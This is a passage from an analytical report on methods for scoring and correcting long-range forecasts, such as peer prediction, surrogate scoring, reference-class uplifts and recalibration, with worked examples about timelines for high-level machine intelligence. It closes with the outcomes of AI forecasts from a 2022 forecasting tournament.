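The forecasts of deaths without new policies could later be checked. The pooled median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the actual figure was nearly 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. If each team's median was near the pooled one, a member who forecast 379,000 deaths for 2020 would have earned less than one who forecast 280,000.

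### Putting something in place of the outcome

Proxy scoring gives a forecast p the score (p − c)², where c is the crowd's average, as ForecastBench does for open questions. When c is right on average, so that it equals the true probability q plus random error, the expected score is

(p − q)² + Var(c).

Random error in the crowd's average adds the same amount to everyone's expected score, so the forecaster closest to the truth still has the lowest one.

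Averages of probabilities tend to be too close to 50%. Each forecaster has only some of the evidence and so forecasts cautiously, which makes the average more cautious than the combined evidence justifies. A common remedy is to push the average away from 50%. In its tests, *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (Wang, Liu and Chen, 2019) uses a version that averages the forecasts' log odds and doubles the result. If everyone says 70%, the odds are 7 to 3. Doubling the log odds squares the odds to 49 to 9, or about 84%.

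A surrogate scoring rule removes bias from a stand-in more exactly, but the analyst has to know how often the stand-in is wrong. Suppose the stand-in is another person's yes-or-no answer. Let e₀ be the chance that it says "yes" when the truth is no, and e₁ the chance that it says "no" when the truth is yes. With the Brier score, a forecast p gets

[(1 − e₀)(1 − p)² − e₁p²] / (1 − e₀ − e₁) if the stand-in says "yes", and

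[(1 − e₁)p² − e₀(1 − p)²] / (1 − e₀ − e₁) if it says "no".

For example, take a forecast of 80%, with e₀ = 10% and e₁ = 30%. If we knew the outcome, the Brier score would be 0.04 for a yes and 0.64 for a no. The surrogate score is

(0.9 × 0.04 − 0.3 × 0.64) / 0.6 = −0.26

after a "yes" from the stand-in, and

(0.7 × 0.64 − 0.1 × 0.04) / 0.6 = 0.74

after a "no". With a known outcome, an 80% forecast could never get either of these scores, but they average out correctly. If the truth is yes, the stand-in says "yes" 70% of the time, and the expected score is 0.7 × (−0.26) + 0.3 × 0.74 = 0.04. If the truth is no, it is 0.1 × (−0.26) + 0.9 × 0.74 = 0.64. Scoring directly against the stand-in would have given 0.22 and 0.58 instead.

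The method needs many questions, both because a single surrogate score can be far off and because it has to estimate the error rates. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, estimate these rates from how often people agree with each other. But agreement can't show who is right. Suppose the truth is yes for 30% of the questions and each person is wrong 20% of the time. People would agree just as often, and on the same answers, if the truth were yes for 70% of the questions and each person were wrong 80% of the time. To distinguish these cases, the method needs outside information about whether yes or no is more often the true answer.

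It also assumes that the questions are similar but independent, and that different people's errors on each question are independent. Neither assumption fits AI timelines. A respondent's dates for a dozen AI milestones all depend on how fast she thinks AI will progress, and most respondents have read about the same results.

### Answers that are more common than people predict

In the Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, respondents give their own answer and predict the share of respondents who will give each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than respondents predicted. Suppose 40% of a panel say that HLMI will arrive by 2050, but the panel predicted that only 25% would say so. Each "yes" scores ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47, and each "no" scores ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22. Respondents earn further points for predicting the shares accurately.

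The reasoning is that people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who believes that HLMI will arrive by 2050 should therefore expect more people to share that view than someone who disagrees would expect. If everyone reasons this way from the same starting beliefs, each person does best by saying what she really thinks, even when she is in the minority.

Lehmann finds that people's starting beliefs often differ a lot. The original truth serum also needs a large panel, and it works for multiple-choice questions but not for probabilities. Experiments have mostly tested a simpler version, in which researchers tell participants that honest answers will earn them the most but don't explain the scoring. This makes answers more honest, but telling participants the same thing might work just as well if the scoring didn't use a truth serum.

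A related method corrects the average forecast by doubling it and subtracting the average prediction of what others would say. If a panel's average date for a technology is 2041, but its members on average expected the others to say 2040, the corrected date is 2042. Unlike the other peer methods, this one can produce a forecast outside the range of the individual forecasts. Wang and colleagues tested it on seven sets of yes-or-no questions, and it did slightly worse than the plain average overall, with a mean Brier score of 0.211 against 0.205.

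### Finding the better forecasters

There is reasonable evidence that peer scores can identify good forecasters. Liu and Chen tried their method on seven sets of human judgements and found that it ranked people's answers much as real scores did. In a large forecasting competition, its estimates also came close to participants' actual average Brier scores.

Wang and colleagues tested five kinds of peer score on 14 datasets, each with between 20 and 3,086 forecasters. Much the same people did well on all five. About half of the forecasters in the top 30% on one score were in the top 30% on all five, and 60% of that half were also in the top 30% for actual accuracy. If peer scores were unrelated to accuracy, we would expect 30%.

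They then averaged the forecasts of only the top 10% by peer score, or the top ten people if that was more. The table shows mean Brier scores when they used the surrogate rule to select forecasters. Their version of the Brier score is twice as large as the one in this report's first section, so the figures here are half of theirs. Seven of the datasets come from forecasting tournaments. In the other seven, participants answered all the questions at once, and the majority was wrong much more often.

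| Method | Tournament datasets | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Average of everyone | 0.085 | 0.205 |
| Average of everyone, pushed towards 0% or 100% | 0.054 | 0.263 |
| Average of those with the best peer scores | 0.059 | 0.166 |
| Average of those with the best peer scores, pushed towards 0% or 100% | 0.051 | 0.206 |

Selecting people by peer score improved the average forecast in both kinds of dataset. In the tournaments, pushing the average of everyone's forecasts towards 0% or 100% achieved most of the same improvement without peer scores. In the other datasets, where the crowd knew less, that adjustment made the average worse than always forecasting 50%, so selection was the safer method.

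Selecting forecasters by their surrogate scores can still make the combined forecast worse. In one dataset, 20 people answered 90 questions, and the majority was right on 62% of them. The plain average of their forecasts scored 0.237, where lower is better. The average of the ten people with the best surrogate scores scored 0.261, which is slightly worse than a coin toss, while the plain average was slightly better than one.

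An AI timeline also has no obvious place in the table. Pushing its probabilities away from 50% would narrow its range, which is the wrong correction if forecasters are already overconfident. Peer selection also works best when each person has answered many separate questions, whereas weighting by coherence needs only a few linked ones from each person. Wang and colleagues saw smaller gains in the tournament whose members had answered the fewest questions. They also warn against relying on peer scores when forecasters discuss the questions first, or when they are machines trained on similar data.

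Peer scores have a worse record outside forecasting. *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (Burrell and Schoenebeck, 2022) tested them as a way to grade students on how well they mark each other's work. Most of the scores measured the quality of the marking little better than simple baselines, and those that measured it best were the easiest to game. Peer marking is harder to score than forecasting in one respect, because each student marks only a few assignments. Lehmann also describes an experiment in which people played a simple peer prediction game over many rounds. They quickly learnt to coordinate on false answers that paid more, while people on a fixed wage were more honest. He doesn't yet recommend any of these methods for science, policy or business.

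### When everyone is five years early

Suppose a technology will arrive in 2045. Two groups of five forecasters rely on the same mistaken trend, which makes each forecast five years earlier than it would otherwise have been. The forecasts in each group are 2036, 2038, 2040, 2042 and 2044. Frida, who has noticed the mistake and forecasts 2045, joins one of the groups. The table scores her group against the other group's median, 2040, and against the actual date.

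| Forecast | Squared distance from the other group's median | Squared distance from the actual date |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 16 | 81 |
| 2038 | 4 | 49 |
| 2040 | 0 | 25 |
| 2042 | 4 | 9 |
| 2044 | 16 | 1 |
| 2045 (Frida) | 25 | 0 |

Frida is exactly right but gets the worst peer score, while the best score goes to someone who is five years off. If an analyst keeps only the three forecasters with the best scores, their average forecast is 2040, so the error is as large as it was without Frida. The forecasts now span four years instead of nine, so the panel also looks more certain.

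If Frida knows what the others think, the prize gives her a reason to hide her disagreement. With the formula for the best forecast, and a prize that matters four times as much to her as being right, she reports

(2045 + 4 × 2040) / 5 = 2041.

An analyst would then see a panel in near agreement, with hardly a trace of the one person who disagreed.

Adding more questions doesn't solve the problem. Suppose forecasters say whether each of 20 technologies will arrive by 2035. Ten will, five will arrive in the five years after that, and five will take longer. Forecasters whose dates are all five years too early will say "yes" to the first 15. They agree on every question, so an analyst who estimates error rates from disagreement finds no errors, even though they said "yes" to half of the technologies that won't arrive in time. A forecaster who gets all 20 right disagrees with them on five. Scored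 against their answers, she gets a Brier score of 0.25 and they get a perfect zero, which is the reverse of their true scores.

Even if the analyst knew the correct error rates, e₀ = 50% and e₁ = 0, the surrogate rule would still rank the forecasters wrongly. It would correctly give the accurate forecaster a score of 0, but it would give the others −0.25, and lower scores are better. This happens because the rule assumes that a forecaster's errors are independent of the stand-in's, while the other forecasters here make the same errors as the stand-in.

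The method that subtracts people's predictions of each other doesn't avoid this, even though it can move a forecast beyond what anyone said. If eight people say 2040, two say 2045, and all ten expect the others to say 2040, the method moves the average from 2041 to 2042. This improves the forecast if the two dissenters are right, but two people with a mistaken theory would produce the same numbers, and the method would then make the forecast worse. If nobody has noticed a mistake they all share, each person expects the others to agree, and the method changes nothing.

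Peer scores can still reduce random error. Suppose two forecasters make independent errors that average zero, with standard deviations of two and six years. The plain average of their forecasts has a standard deviation of 3.2 years. If peer scores on many questions show which forecaster is more reliable, an analyst can give that forecaster 90% of the weight, which cuts the standard deviation by 40%, to 1.9 years. Now suppose that both forecasters are also five years too early on average. The typical (root mean square) error is then √(3.2² + 5²), or 5.9 years, for the plain average and 5.3 years for the weighted one, a reduction of only a tenth. The analyst cannot detect the shared five-year error from the peer scores.

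Karger and colleagues rely on forecasters' strong track records to keep shared bias small. This works well for a question about next month, because the forecasters have had plenty of feedback on similar questions, but nobody has had feedback on questions like the arrival of HLMI. Karger and colleagues' own teams, chosen for their track records, underestimated deaths by about 100,000 on a question only five months ahead.

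### Good predictors of other people

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argued for a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity's survival. Feedback on such threats comes too slowly to reward accuracy, so the paper proposed testing how well top forecasters predict each other's judgements. A few months later, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest attempt to use this skill on long-range questions, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which lasted from June to October 2022.

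The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a tournament among superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. Participants could earn bonuses for writing persuasive arguments and for accurately predicting each other's forecasts. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6% and the chance of a catastrophe, including extinction, at 20%. The median superforecaster put them at 1% and 9%. Few people changed their minds during the tournament, despite the bonuses for persuasion.

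Participants who were better at predicting the other participants' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction, whatever the source of the risk. One interpretation is that they were better forecasters in general, in which case we should lower our own estimates of these risks. This would resemble the pattern in the 14 datasets, where people with good peer scores tended to be more accurate.

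But the same pattern could appear if everyone were equally skilled, because people tend to assume that others think as they do. Suppose the median participant gives extinction a 3% chance, and each participant's guess at this median falls halfway between their own estimate and 3%. Someone whose own estimate is 1% will guess 2% and be off by one point, while someone whose estimate is 21% will guess 12% and be off by nine. An estimate can be far above 3% but not far below it, so a score in percentage points would favour people with low estimates. The participants with the highest estimates would look like poor judges of their peers even if they were right about the risk.

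We also can't tell from the result whether to move a timeline earlier or later. Someone can expect AGI within ten years and think it will be safe, or expect it in 2090 and think it will be a disaster.

The institute treats skill at predicting other forecasters as a possible early sign of long-range accuracy and plans to test this. The tournament included questions for 2024, 2030 and 2050, so researchers can eventually see whether the people who predicted their peers well in 2022 also forecast events accurately. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had outcomes, and superforecasters and experts had done about equally well on them overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Outcomes can reveal an error that the whole panel shares, which researchers can't measure by comparing its members with each other.

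## Borrowing the size of the error from other forecasts

The outcome of a forecast about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) isn't known yet, but an analyst can measure how far off many older forecasts on other topics were and correct the new forecast for an error of the same size. However, there is little evidence that borrowed corrections help with forecasts more than a year or two ahead.

### Multiplying the wait

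The analyst first needs a reference class, a set of past cases that seem to resemble the present one. For each case, the analyst divides the actual wait by the forecast wait:

R = actual wait / forecast wait.

If someone forecast in 1990 that an event would happen in 2000, and it happened in 2005, the ratio is 1.5. Ratios can't fall below zero but have no upper limit, so it is convenient to assume that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Let r be the median ratio and s the standard deviation of the logarithms. If a new forecast has a median wait of m years, the corrected probability of arrival within t years is

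F(t) = Φ([ln t − ln(m × r)] / s),

where Φ is the standard cumulative bell curve.

In an invented example, a forecaster's median wait is 10 years, the median ratio in the class is 1.5, and s is 0.6. The corrected median is 10 × 1.5 = 15 years. An 80% range extends 1.28 standard deviations to each side on the log scale, so dividing and multiplying 15 by e^(1.28 × 0.6), or about 2.16, gives a range of about 7 to 32 years. The chance of arrival within the original 10 years falls from 50% to 25%.

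The median ratio corrects for timing optimism, and the spread of the ratios corrects for overconfidence. The forecaster's own range doesn't affect the result. This helps if such ranges are usually too narrow, but it wastes information if this forecaster is one of the few with well-calibrated ranges.

Multiplying also assumes that errors grow in proportion to how far ahead a forecast looks. Suppose every forecast in the class looked ten years ahead and the typical event came five years late. The analyst could multiply the next forecast by 1.5 or add five years to it. Both rules give the same result for another ten-year forecast. For a 40-year forecast, the first adds twenty years and the second adds five, and nothing in the class shows which is better.

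The choice of cases can determine whether the correction moves a forecast earlier or later. The energy models' solar forecasts have a ratio below 0.2, while most of the failed cultured-meat forecasts have ratios above 1. The technology forecasts that Fye studied were too early about as often as too late. Their median ratio is near 1, so using them would widen a new forecast without moving its median.

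### Including forecasts that are still open

A reference class of slow technologies will contain censored forecasts, whose events haven't happened yet. For each of these, the analyst knows only a minimum for the ratio. For example, the five invented projects from the section on past forecasts all began in 1980 and were forecast to finish in 1990. By the end of 2000, three had finished, with ratios of 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. The other two were still going after 20 years, so their ratios were at least 2.

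The analyst looks for the r and s that make this record most probable. Each finished project contributes the probability density of its ratio. Each open project contributes the probability of not having finished yet,

1 − Φ([ln c − ln r] / s),

where c is the time since the forecast divided by the forecast wait, here 20/10 = 2.

The finished projects alone give r = 1.13 and s = 0.26. With those values, a project would have a 1.4% chance of being unfinished after 20 years, but two of the five were unfinished at that point. Fitting all five projects gives r = 1.64 and s = 0.53, which raises that chance to 35%. The table applies each estimate to a new forecast with a median of 10 years.

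| How the analyst treats the two open projects | Median ratio | Spread (s) | Corrected median | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 1.13 | 0.26 | 11 years | 8–16 years |
| Counts them as finishing at the end of 2000 | 1.42 | 0.34 | 14 years | 9–22 years |
| Uses the probability of not having finished | 1.64 | 0.53 | 16 years | 8–32 years |
| Waits until both have finished, in 2020 | 1.70 | 0.56 | 17 years | 8–35 years |

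Leaving out the open projects makes the forecast too early and too steep. The third method gets close to the right answer twenty years before the last project finishes.

The match wouldn't usually be this good with only five cases. The bell curve also implies that every project finishes eventually. If some never will, the analyst has to add a separate probability of "never", and an unfinished project looks the same whether it is late or will never finish.

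### Uplifts for public projects

Planners have used corrections like this for decades. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) distinguishes two ways of estimating how long a project will take. The internal approach is to think about the particular project and what might go wrong with it. Each problem, such as a strike or a late delivery, is unlikely, so the planner tends to ignore it, even though at least one may well occur. If there are ten independent problems with a 10% chance each, the chance of at least one is 65%. The external approach is to look up how long similar projects took. Kahneman and Tversky expect this to work better than adding slack to the internal estimate, because people tend to stay too close to the number they started with.

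They also suggest a way to find a reference class for a new technology. The costs of two development projects may not be comparable, but the percentages by which they exceed their budgets are easier to compare, because those depend on how realistic the planners were. The ratio of the actual wait to the forecast wait uses the same idea.

The British government has turned the external approach into standard percentages, or uplifts. The figures in HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* come from a 2002 review of large public projects by the consultancy Mott MacDonald. A planner without better data starts with these:

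| Type of project | Added to duration | Added to capital cost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 4% | 24% |
| Non-standard buildings | 39% | 51% |
| Standard civil engineering | 20% | 44% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 25% | 66% |
| Equipment and development | 54% | 200% |

These figures are the average past overruns for projects at the outline business case stage, although the Treasury calls them upper bounds. Earlier estimates may need larger uplifts. In the Treasury's example, planners expect a specialist hospital to take 28 months, and the 39% uplift raises this to almost 39 months. If they have dealt with some common causes of delay, for instance by using an experienced contractor, the uplift falls to about 30% and the estimate to 36 months. Planners could easily be too optimistic about how well they have dealt with these causes, so the Treasury wants independent verification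 before they reduce an uplift.

The approach is still in official use. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) has a chapter on adjusting for optimism bias. Transport has separate guidance, *Procedures for dealing with optimism bias in transport planning*, by the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI. It discusses the causes of the bias and the institutions that allow it.

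The 54% overrun for equipment and development projects doesn't transfer directly to AI, although the category includes "leading edge projects" and the figure is close to the ratio of 1.5 in the invented example. Someone had specified and costed these projects, and their delays often came from the planning itself. For non-standard buildings, the largest single contributor to delay was an inadequate business case, which accounted for 22% of the overrun. HLMI has no business case, so this cause of delay doesn't apply to it.

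### Moving towards the average

Kahneman and Tversky's own correction works differently from an uplift. They argue that people make predictions as extreme as their impressions, even when impressions are a poor guide to outcomes. An editor who loves a manuscript might predict sales of 12,000 copies, although similar books sell 4,000 on average. If she can tell which of two books will sell better 80% of the time, Kahneman and Tversky estimate the correlation between her predictions and actual sales as 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The corrected prediction keeps only that share of the distance from the average:

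4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800.

When the forecast is a date, this can contradict an uplift. Suppose technologies at a certain stage take an average of 30 years to reach the market, and the correlation between forecast and actual waits is 0.4 (these numbers are also invented).

| Forecast wait | After a 1.5 uplift | After moving towards the average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 15 years | 22 years |
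| 60 years | 90 years | 42 years |

Both methods move the early forecast later. The uplift also moves the late forecast later, and is the right correction if all forecasters are too optimistic. The other method moves the late forecast earlier, and is right if forecasters on both sides rely too heavily on weak evidence about the particular technology.

Kahneman and Tversky also give a formula for the width of the range for one case, c × √(1 − ρ²), where c is the width of the range for the whole class and ρ is the correlation. With a correlation of 0.4, the result is 92% of c, so an expert at that level should give a range almost as wide as someone who knows only the class would.

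They stress that nobody had systematically evaluated these procedures. They also give the date of an effective cure for leukaemia as an example of an essentially unique prediction, with little information about similar cases. The date of HLMI seems at least as unusual.

### Recalibrating a whole curve

If past forecasters gave probabilities, an analyst can look for a formula that would have made those probabilities more accurate and apply it to new ones. This is statistical recalibration. Han and Budescu (2022), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, developed a version for whole probability curves. It divides the possible outcomes into C bins, and changes each cumulative probability F into F′ by the rule

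(C − 1) × F′ / (1 − F′) = [(C − 1) × F / (1 − F)]^γ.

A single parameter, γ, controls the correction. If γ is 1, the probabilities stay the same. Every probability moves towards 1/C if γ is below 1 and away from 1/C if it is above 1.

Han and Budescu tested the method on nearly 100 economists' forecasts of inflation, growth and unemployment for the European Central Bank. In early 2001, one economist gave cumulative probabilities of 15%, 65% and 95% for the middle bins of that year's inflation. The best γ for this forecast, 0.62, changes these to 13%, 40% and 74% and cuts the Brier score by 45%. Part of the improvement comes from moving the whole forecast upwards, which raises the median by one bin. This helped because inflation turned out higher than the economist expected.

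This matters for timelines because widening a forecast with this formula also makes it later. The table applies a γ of 0.62 to the fusion engineer's forecast from the first section, with four bins that end in 2035, 2040, 2045 and 2050 and a fifth for later or never. For comparison, the third column uses the ordinary two-outcome version (C = 2), which pulls each probability towards 50%.

| Plant opens by | Engineer's forecast | Pulled towards 50% | Han and Budescu's formula |
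|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 14% | 24% | 16% |
| 2040 | 50% | 50% | 37% |
| 2045 | 86% | 76% | 65% |
| 2050 | 98% | 92% | 87% |

The two-outcome version leaves the median at 2040, while Han and Budescu's version moves it to about 2042. The size of the shift also depends on how many bins the analyst uses. Someone who thinks the engineer is overconfident but not too optimistic should use the two-outcome version.

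The 45% improvement required knowing the outcome before choosing γ, so Han and Budescu also ran a realistic test. They took γ from the previous round of forecasts that had come due and applied it to the next round. The table shows how much the average Brier score changed (a fall is an improvement).

| Forecast horizon | Inflation | Growth | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current year | −32% | −32% | −32% |
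| Next year | −1% | +11% | +4% |
| Year after next | +33% | +48% | +16% |
| Five or six years ahead | +4% | +1% | +13% |

The correction clearly helped forecasts for the current year but mostly made those for later years worse. This is discouraging, because it would be hard to find a closer reference class than the same survey's earlier forecasts of the same quantity. One likely reason for the poor results is that each γ came from a single earlier outcome, so the correction largely reflected whatever had surprised the economists that time. A longer record would help, but an analyst has to wait 20 years to see the first errors in 20-year forecasts.

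Many published recalibration methods also correct underconfidence, the opposite fault. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models hedge when they forecast, for example by answering 60% when 85% would be right. It corrects this with Platt scaling, which pushes probabilities towards 0% or 100%, much as a γ above 1 does. A γ of 2 in the two-outcome formula would narrow the fusion engineer's 80% range from 2034–2046 to about 2037–2043. An overconfident forecast needs a γ below 1, such as 0.5, which would widen the range to roughly 2030–2050.

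### Ranges built from past errors

Recalibration needs forecasters who stated probabilities, but many forecasts are single numbers. Krüger and Plett (2024), in *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts*, add ranges to such forecasts by using past errors. If X is the forecast and e is the error (actual value minus forecast), then

P(actual value ≤ y) = P(e ≤ y − X),

so the spread of past errors gives the range around the new forecast.

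Errors depend heavily on how far ahead the forecast is made. Krüger and Plett had 1,307 forecasts of German economic growth for the years 1991 to 2022, made at 525 different distances from the end of the target year. That is only two or three errors for each distance, so they also used errors from similar distances and required the range never to shrink as the distance increased. For a forecast made in mid-September, their 80% range is about ±0.35 percentage points for the current year and ±2 points for the next. In tests on German and US data, the ranges contained the actual value about as often as they should, and they clearly did better than the ranges from a survey of US economists.

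This is the best evidence that borrowing the size of the error from other forecasts can work. But Krüger and Plett needed about thirty years of outcomes, and they looked no more than two years ahead. The 1,307 forecasts also provide less evidence than they seem to, because they cover only about 32 years of growth, and all forecasts for the same year share one outcome.

Their formulas would need changing for arrival dates. They assume that uncertainty about a year's growth eventually stops increasing as forecasts look further ahead, which is reasonable because growth in any one year rarely strays far from normal. A technology's arrival date has no such limit. If an analyst borrowed errors from ten-year forecasts and assumed that errors level off for longer forecasts, the range for a 40-year forecast would probably be much too narrow.

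### Starting from years without success

Sometimes the only outcome on record is that the event hasn't happened yet. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession turns this into a probability. It assumes that the event has the same chance p of happening each year, and that before the first year every p from 0% to 100% is equally likely. After n years without the event, the probability that it happens next year is

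1 / (n + 2),

and the probability that it happens within the next k years is

k / (n + k + 1).

Many people date the start of AI research to a meeting at Dartmouth College in 1956. After 70 years without human-level AI, Laplace's rule gives a 1/72 (1.4%) chance that it arrives in the next year, a 24/95 (25%) chance that it arrives within 24 years, and a median wait of 71 years. The median wait gets longer with each year that passes without human-level AI, because each such year is evidence that the annual probability is low. If the hazard rate were constant and known, the median wait would stay the same.

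*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, applies the rule to AGI and finds it far too aggressive. The rule implies that in 1956 there was a 50% chance of AGI within one year and a 91% chance within ten. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of how long each trial lasts. The ten-year figure falls to 83% if a trial lasts two years instead of one, and rises to 99% if it lasts a month.

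Davidson replaces the 50% with a lower first-trial probability, 1/N, which reflects how hard the task looked at the outset. He also adds a parameter v, called the number of virtual successes, which controls how slowly failures lower the estimate. After n failed years, the chance for the next year is

1 / (N + n/v).

Laplace's rule is the special case where N = 2 and v = 1. Davidson keeps v at or near 1, where it makes little difference, and prefers a first-trial probability between 1/1,000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value. The table gives the chance, as of 2026, of AGI within 24 years under these choices, with v = 1. The start dates are the Industrial Revolution, the Dartmouth meeting, and the time when computing power comparable to a human brain's may have become affordable.

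| Start date | Laplace (1/2) | 1/100 | 1/300 | 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 10% | 7% | 4% | 2% |
| 1956 | 25% | 12% | 6% | 2% |
| 2000 | 47% | 16% | 7% | 2% |

Under Laplace's rule, moving the start date from 1800 to 2000 makes the estimated probability of AGI almost five times as high. With Davidson's central value for the first-trial probability, the start date hardly matters, but the estimate then depends on that value.

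Davidson uses reference classes to choose the first-trial probability. One class is ambitious technologies that a scientific field is explicitly trying to build. He lists 11 examples, with a median completion time of 75 years. With v = 1, that median corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/76, which is above his preferred range. But a list of achievements can leave out ambitions that came to nothing, which would make this estimate too high. He also considers how rarely technologies have transformed work and society, and this rarity suggests a lower probability. He calls all of these arguments fairly weak and says that others could reasonably differ from his figures by a factor of three or more.

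He also tries defining a trial as a percentage increase in total research effort or in the computing power behind AI systems. Both are growing fast, so the next few years contain many trials. This raises his central estimate of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8% using research effort, and to 15% using computing power. He then combines the approaches, with weights set by intuition, and allows a 10% chance that AGI is impossible. This gives 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

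A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a LessWrong explanation of the model, calls the model useless because AI research had no clear first trial whose chance of success we could use to estimate the chances of later ones. Davidson argues that the model only needs to produce a reasonable spread of probability over time, and that his results depend more on the inputs than on the idea of separate trials.

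A more practical problem is that the model, by design, leaves out how close AI systems are to AGI. With years as trials, Laplace's rule lowers the chance of AGI in the next year from 1/66 in 2020 to 1/72 in 2026, regardless of what AI systems learned to do in between. In 2021, Davidson thought this made the near-term probabilities too high, because the best systems were far from AGI. Rapid progress since then would weaken that objection and could make the probabilities too low. He intended the result as a starting point to combine with other evidence, and it shouldn't override a forecast that already uses such evidence.

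### Panels with wider expertise

Savage and colleagues propose a different response to the poor record of technology forecasts. Over several rounds, they would combine the judgements of technical experts with those of people who understand public policy and how new technologies spread. In the pilot study mentioned earlier, forecasters briefed on policy, economic and social factors gave wider ranges than those who received no help.

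The briefings address a cause of overconfidence that Kahneman and Tversky also identify. Experts often assume normal conditions without saying so, and their ranges leave out wars, depressions and changes of policy. Kahneman and Tversky say that telling people to widen their ranges does little, partly because nobody knows how much to widen them. A briefing at least gives forecasters specific reasons to widen their ranges.

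But the pilot doesn't show that the wider ranges were better calibrated. The method also leaves the size of the correction to the forecasters' judgement, so an analyst can't apply a number from the pilot to someone else's forecast. A mixed panel might move dates as well as widen ranges, since *Past speculations of the future* reports that the most knowledgeable experts tended to be the most optimistic.

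Some of the briefing material would be irrelevant to forecasting HLMI, which concerns feasibility and not adoption. That material would help more with forecasting job losses. Policy and economics could still affect when HLMI becomes feasible, through research funding or the supply of chips.

### When the class may be the wrong one

All of these methods except the briefings assume that past cases are a guide to the new one, and the assumption matters most when the correction moves the median. Suppose one kind of technology typically takes 1.5 times as long as forecast, and another takes two-thirds as long. A forecaster gives a new technology a median of 10 years, and an analyst who thinks it is the slow kind changes this to 15. If the analyst is right, the median error disappears. If the technology is the fast kind, its typical wait is 6.7 years, and the corrected forecast is too long by a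 factor of 2.25, compared with 1.5 for the original.

Measured by squared log error, the full correction beats no correction only if the analyst is more than 75% sure of the class. A smaller correction is better when the class is in doubt. The table assumes the same spread within each kind as before (s = 0.6) and treats the combined forecast as a single bell curve on the log scale.

| Confidence that the technology is the slow kind | Best multiplier | Corrected median | 80% range |
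|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.50 | 15 years | 7–32 years |
| 75% | 1.22 | 12 years | 5–30 years |
| 50% | 1.00 | 10 years | 4–25 years |

Doubt about the class reduces the shift but increases the relative width of the range. At 50%, only the widening remains, as the mixed record of cultured meat and solar power also suggested.

An analyst can partly test whether classes of technology resemble each other by leaving out one class at a time, estimating its ratio from the others, and checking whether that estimate improves its forecasts. If cultured meat and solar power were the only classes, both would fail this test. Adding more classes would make the test more informative, but it still couldn't show that the next technology resembles any of them.

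It may help to match forecasts by the cause of their error instead of by their subject. A company that needs investors has a reason to announce early dates whether it develops cultivated meat or AI. An anonymous survey respondent has much less reason to give an early date, even if she is forecasting the same AI milestone as the company. So a record of over-optimistic company announcements would justify moving the company's date later, but not hers.

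## What resolved AI forecasts show about the direction of error

Earlier forecasts about AI are the most obvious reference class for a new one. Nobody has yet built a machine that can do every task, so forecasts of one have either failed or are still open. But people have also forecast test scores, games, driverless cars and household robots, and many of those forecasts can now be checked. Forecasting panels have repeatedly underestimated how well AI systems would do on tests, while company executives expected driverless cars far too soon. Because the errors go in both directions, an analyst can't tell from them alone which way to move an AI timeline.

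### Test scores in the 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 superforecasters and experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ended shortly before ChatGPT came out. Participants also predicted each other's forecasts. Four of the 38 questions with known outcomes are about AI results that occurred, and the table shows the average probabilities that participants gave them.

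| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Language models scored higher on all three tests than either group expected, so both underestimated the pace of progress. How badly they did depends on how far the four results share a cause. Suppose each figure is the chance of a result at least this good. If the results were independent, the superforecasters' figures imply a chance of one in 32,000 for all four together, and the experts' figures imply one in 500. But the same advances in language models contributed to all four. If an Olympiad gold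 would always have come with the three test scores, the chance of all four is the chance of the gold, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The experts' figure is about one in twelve, so a good forecaster could have made the same error through bad luck.

The Olympiad question is also subject to selection bias. Participants forecast the year in which AI would win gold, and a question of this kind resolves as soon as AI succeeds but stays open until then. Milestones that AI reaches early therefore enter the set of scored forecasts before those it reaches late.

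The superforecasters overestimated progress in some technologies outside AI. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and the experts 600,000.

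Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them less wrong about AI but more wrong about climate technology. Their better AI forecasts may therefore be due partly to general optimism about technology, and not only to a better understanding of AI.

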